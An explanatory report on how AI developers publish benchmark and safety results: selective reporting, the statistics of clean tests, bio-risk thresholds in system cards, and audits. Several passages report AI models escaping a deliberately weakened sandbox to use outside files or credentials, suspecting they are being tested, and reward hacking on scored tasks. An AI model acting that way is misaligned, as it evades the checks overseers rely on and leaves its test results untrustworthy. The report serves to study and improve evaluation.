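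Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA Diamond scores with its independent runs, using one model from each laboratory. For Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick and several others, the difference was no larger than one standard error. This suggests that those published scores are accurate, but a developer can publish only accurate scores and still leave out bad ones.

### What developers have left out

Direct evidence of withheld scores is scarce because those scores are not published. *GardenBench* (2026) says that model providers can publish benchmarks where they do well and leave out the rest. Baack and colleagues likewise describe the benchmarks that developers highlight as a curated subset of the tests they run internally. Their data show that these choices vary widely, with the most popular benchmark, the mathematics exam AIME 2025, appearing in 46.8% of the release announcements they analyzed.

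A missing score on the mathematics exam doesn't prove that a developer hid it. Some of the models make images, audio or video, so there is no reason to test them on mathematics, and others may have been released before the exam was. The researchers also looked only at announcements, so a score missing from one could still be in the system card.

In February 2025, xAI published a chart of AIME 2025 scores that compared its Grok 3 models with OpenAI's o3-mini-high under different rules. The Grok 3 models were scored on the most common of 64 answers to each question, while o3-mini-high had only one attempt. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports that with one attempt each, Grok 3 scored 77.3% and Grok 3 mini 82%, both below o3-mini-high's 86.6%. xAI had published its single-attempt scores too, so the missing figure was o3-mini-high's score on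 the most common of 64 answers. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although TechCrunch's *Did xAI lie about Grok 3’s benchmarks?* (2025) pointed out that those compared OpenAI's own models.

A developer can also fill every cell in a results table and still hide weak results by testing different versions of a model on different benchmarks. In an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Meta had earlier denied boosting its scores by publishing results from an internal version.

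Comparison tables by outsiders can have the same fault without any intent to mislead. *Fugu vs GLM-5.2 vs Mythos*, by the journalist Singh, compares systems from Anthropic, Sakana AI and Z.ai on ten benchmarks. Sakana's Fugu has no reported score on five of them. Anthropic's column is full, but it combines scores from Mythos, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, so it doesn't describe any one model a customer could buy.

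Developers sometimes give a reason for dropping a benchmark. Anthropic left MRCR out of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and an Anthropic engineer later said the company was phasing it out. He argued that MRCR uses distracting passages to trick the model, which isn't how people use long documents, and that another test, GraphWalks, is a better guide to reasoning over them. The explanation is reasonable, and Anthropic did publish Opus 4.7's poor MRCR scores. But the engineer gave it after those scores had come out, and a new model can do badly on a benchmark that is also a poor guide to real use. Without Mythos Preview's score, an outsider can't tell whether a poor result was also a reason for leaving MRCR out.

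OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed that a developer may have several values for the same cell in a benchmark table. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the launch page. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copies, then 2%, then 4.2% again. On the hardest FrontierMath problems, the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Some changes favored competitors, such as Fable 5.1's increase from 56.6% to 58.1% on a healthcare benchmark.

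OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model checkpoint, the software around it and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. That could account for the small changes, but a hallucination rate that halves and then doubles needs a fuller explanation. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card didn't say how many items were in the hallucination test.

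Developers sometimes publish benchmark tables in which competitors beat their own model. *The table was honest* (onyxdigital, 2026) reports that competitors had the best score on seven of the ten benchmarks in the table xAI released with Grok 4.6 in August 2026. Readers still can't tell from the table which benchmarks, if any, xAI ran and left out.

### What would settle the question for Model A

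The buyer could test Model A on benchmark 7, using the same harness and settings as for B's score. A random sample of items may be enough, because the predicted score of 50.2 is so far above the break-even score of 32.6. If A got 50 out of 100 randomly chosen items right, the 95% interval would run from about 40% to 60%, which would rule out the low score the buyer was worried about. A score of 50% would also leave more room for error on benchmarks 6 and 8, because A would then fall behind B only if it averaged under 42 on them, which is 8.7 points below the additive prediction. If A got only 35 items right, the buyer would need to run more items.

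Outside checks of this kind aren't always available. Reuel and colleagues found second sources for very few published scores, and some models are hard to test from outside. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that nobody outside Anthropic could independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5, which the company hadn't released publicly. Testers at Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and they included those answers in the score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. A buyer should use the set of scores that matches how staff will use the product.

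Preregistration, in which the developer fixes its list of tests in advance, would make later omissions visible. For tests of chemical and biological risk, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) similarly proposes that developers publicly register, in advance, an indicative set of results that could signal a substantial increase in risk.

A list of planned tests doesn't show how many times the developer ran each one, so the buyer would also want a log of every run, including abandoned runs, with the date, exact model version, settings and score. The archived copies of OpenAI's launch page were a crude log of published scores, but they didn't include the runs behind them. A developer that considers its full log too sensitive to publish could show it to an independent auditor, who would confirm only whether benchmark 7 was in it and whether the score was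 above 32.6.

The auditor would still have to trust that the log was complete. Benchmark makers who keep their questions private and run the tests themselves could avoid that problem, because every attempt would pass through their computers. A developer can run a public benchmark such as GPQA Diamond on its own machines as often as it likes, and only its own staff would know.

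## Judging safety when only some cases were tested

If Model A does well on benchmark 7, the buyer can be fairly confident that it is at least as capable as Model B. But a hospital that wants to use Model A to summarize patient notes also needs to know how often it makes dangerous mistakes, such as leaving out a drug allergy. If a model gets 99% of summaries right, a hospital that produces 2,000 a day would still get 20 bad ones.

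Safety testers also choose cases to look for particular faults, so the failure rate in a test is a poor forecast of the rate in ordinary use. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it gave the model more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks. That rate doesn't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use, where most tasks give a model no reason to escape.

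When a test finds few or no failures, the system may be safe or the test may be weak. One way to tell is to run the same test on a model known to have the fault. In one test, two earlier models, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, went outside the sandbox in 39% and 21% of the tasks, so the test can detect this behavior. However, models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did.

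A weak test can also hide growth in a dangerous ability. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models o3 and o1 had both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one right answer per question. The test measures how well models find what went wrong in laboratory procedures. The test's makers later ran a harder version, in which a model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that the easier version may have been unable to detect the improvement.

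### What a test with no failures can rule out

Suppose the hospital checks 300 independent summaries by Model A and finds no dangerous omissions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a test of n cases would find no failures only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

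p ≈ 3/n

With 300 cases, the failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1%.

| Cases tested, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If a hospital checks 300 AI-written summaries and finds no dangerous omissions, it can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of summaries contain one. A single failure among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. A hospital that can accept only one dangerous omission in 10,000 summaries would have to check about 30,000 and find none.

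The rule holds only if the cases are independent. If the 300 summaries came from only 30 patients, and the model failed on either all of a patient's summaries or none, the hospital would have only 30 independent cases and a limit of about 10%. The rule also requires the checkers to notice every failure. If clinicians miss 40% of dangerous omissions because they share a gap in knowledge or are in a hurry, the limit rises from 1% to 1.7%.

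The limit applies only to cases like those tested. Suppose 2% of the hospital's patients have had an organ transplant, and none of them were in the test. The test gives no limit for these patients, so the model could fail on every one of their summaries. The limit for all patients together is therefore 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100%, or about 3%.

The same problem arises when testers use only ordinary requests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use on the AILuminate safety benchmark. Every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

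### Publishing one clean test out of five

A developer could make an unsafe model look safe by running several small tests and publishing only the best result. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and each test has 100 cases. The chance that one test finds no failures is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. If the developer runs five such tests, the chance that at least one finds no failures is 1 − 0.63<sup>5</sup>, or about 90%.

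Publishing only that test would mislead readers. The five tests include 500 cases in total and would produce five failures on average. The chance that none of the 500 cases would fail is 0.7%.

A model that never fails always passes the test, while a model with a 1% failure rate passes a single planned test 37% of the time. The model that never fails is therefore 2.7 times as likely to produce a clean result (1/0.37). If the developer runs five tests and publishes only the best, the ratio falls to 1.1 (1/0.90), and a clean result barely helps the reader tell the two models apart.

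The 3/n rule also stops working when only a clean result from several tests is reported. A clean 100-case test normally puts an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate, because a model that fails 3% of cases would pass the whole test only 5% of the time. But that model would pass at least one of five such tests 23% of the time. A reader who knew about the other four tests would have to raise the limit to about 4.5% to be 95% confident.

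### Which safety topics people test

Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, had published results on nine capability benchmarks and nine shared safety or "responsible AI" benchmarks. By our count, its tables show results for 36 of the 63 pairs of model and capability benchmark (57%), compared with 5 of the 63 pairs for safety (8%). Three of those five results are for Claude Opus 4.5.

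According to the report, the empty cells don't mean that safety is ignored by developers, who also run their own tests. For example, OpenAI's October 2026 system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, has sections on jailbreaks, mental health, hallucinations and obeying restrictions. But buyers can't easily compare models when each developer uses different tests.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider set of topics and many more models. The researchers read 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each for detail on seven topics: 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result, and 3 for a result with enough detail to understand how the test was done. We calculated the averages below from the paper's quarterly figures.

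| Topic | Average detail in developers' release reports (0 to 3) | What outsiders add |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.91 | Frequent, detailed tests |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.72 | Often the most thorough tests |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | Often the most thorough tests |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 | Estimates that depend on developers' data |
| Financial costs | 0.54 | Estimates that depend on developers' data |
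| Privacy | 0.28 | Limited by a lack of reliable methods |
| Working conditions of data labelers and moderators | 0.12 | Almost nothing |

The paper gives average scores of 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for outsiders. The developers' average seems too high, because 0.77 is also the average for academic developers, who scored best, and the quarterly figures give an average of 0.56 for all 186 reports. The two groups' scores are also hard to compare, because the researchers searched for outside studies by topic. Nearly every study they found therefore reported something on its topic, while a developer's report scored 0 on each topic it left out. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, so a badly designed test could still score 3.

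Some of the gaps seem deliberate. Developers as a group once published information about environmental costs but have largely stopped, and our averages for this category fell from 1.7 in 2022 to 0.2 in 2025. The mix of developers changed over those years, but the researchers also found declines within individual companies. In one of their ten interviews, someone from a for-profit developer said companies stay silent about the environment because they don't want to look bad. Another said their company played down bias because of the political climate. We can't tell from ten interviews how common these motives are, but they do show that some omissions depend on what the results might reveal.

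More third-party results are becoming available. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker with 17 safety benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA. One measures "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The five best models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, did this between 0.7% and 9.5% of the time. Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself and controls what it publishes. But it also does private testing for AI developers, and NVIDIA makes its own AI models, so readers should check how Gray Swan's conflict-of-interest policy deals with both.

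### A biology trial with nine successes

Even a careful safety study can be inconclusive if the outcome it measures is rare. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the 76 in the other could use only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, and the people assessing their samples didn't know which group each came from.

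The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was with the internet alone.

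The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. By our estimate, it would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance. The main result therefore doesn't show that AI makes no difference.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined data from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. An analysis chosen after the fact deserves less trust than a planned one, but this one used much more of the data, so it gives a better estimate of the effect's size. It suggests a modest benefit, probably no larger than 2.6-fold.

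That limit applies to beginners using the models of mid-2025. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the trial ended, and the trial didn't test anything newer than Claude Opus 4.1. More skilled users might get more out of the same models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. The models ran without their usual safety filters, which made the trial stricter in one respect, but the researchers still warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

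The trial also shows that benchmark scores can overstate a risk. The researchers chose these models because they did well on biology benchmarks, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Video may be better than text at showing someone how to handle cells.

### Tracing one conclusion in a system card

A developer's system card combines many test results into a few conclusions about safety. A reader can judge how well supported a conclusion is by examining the threshold, the tests, people's judgments about the results, the safeguards and any outside checks. The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 concludes that the model is below a threshold called CB-2.

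Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new weapons among recent changes to company policy. A reader comparing conclusions from before and after that change should check that both use the same definition.

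thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the card's account of one test. Teams of experts used the model to work on one of two scenarios, which involved either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders scored their reports. The results point in different directions:

- No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The graders estimated that producing the same work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out seven weeks earlier.
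- Of the 32 participants, 27 said that they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.

The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's conclusion. The other two results suggest that the model is a substantial and growing help, but they are people's estimates of what would have happened without it. Hong and colleagues could measure the effect of AI directly because half of their participants had none.

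Anthropic judged that these results did not amount to replacing a rare expert, citing the model's "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the originality of a small variation on existing work. thezvi agrees with the decision but says Anthropic should make clear how high the numbers would have to go to trigger the threshold.

This matters more when a developer judges each model against the one before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 justified the same conclusion partly by saying that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had judged "with some uncertainty". A series of modest improvements could eventually carry a model past the threshold even if none of them looked decisive.

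According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. Fable blocks most biology research requests and passes them to an older model, Opus 5. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. The drop could mean fewer false alarms or more missed dangers, and the number of blocks alone isn't enough to tell which.

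The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model before its release. Each outside test supports the CB-2 conclusion only if it covered biology. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic cited METR's findings to support a different conclusion, about the model's ability to automate AI research. The tested version matters too. According to a passage quoted by thezvi, METR received an early version of the newer model that was better at AI research than the released version.

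Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this information. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, quote Anthropic's promise to publish key information about its tests, "not including sensitive details", and accept that some details could help people misuse a model. Publishing test questions can also spoil a test, because later models may see the answers in training. These reasons are convincing for weapon-related questions and answers, but much less so for the feasibility score that would trigger CB-2, which would be of little use to anyone trying to build a weapon.

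### Reporting standards and outside audits

STREAM, proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria, of which up to 23 apply to any one test. The criteria cover the number of test items, the grading, the safeguards in force, how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, and how human experts did on the same test. Under STREAM, developers should also state in advance what result would prove their conclusion wrong, which would answer thezvi's complaint. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

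*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly. None included an example question, a full description of how the testers prompted the model, or an explanation of what would disprove the conclusion. These reports came out before STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time, so they can't show whether the standard has improved anything.

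Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers couldn't see how it compared with human experts. When the researchers added experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

STREAM doesn't cover studies of how much AI helps people, so it wouldn't apply to the biology trial or to Anthropic's exercise with expert teams. Like the general reporting schemes, it also can't reveal unpublished results, so a developer could meet every criterion for one clean test and never mention the other four.

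An auditor with access to the developer's records could find the other four. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts check developers' safety claims using non-public information, including internal records and interviews with staff. They define four levels of assurance. At level 1, the highest anyone reaches today, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, so they might see only the tests it chooses to show. Level 2 gives auditors more access and covers the whole company, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

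More access won't help if the auditor depends on the developer's goodwill. Developers can strongly influence when an outside assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a favorable auditor. They also want auditors to set their own criteria. An auditor who only confirms that a developer ran its tests as described would approve even a weak test.

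Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks, as developers change their models and the software around them. Under the proposal, findings would lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A hospital relying on an audit of Model A should check that the audit covers the version its staff are using.
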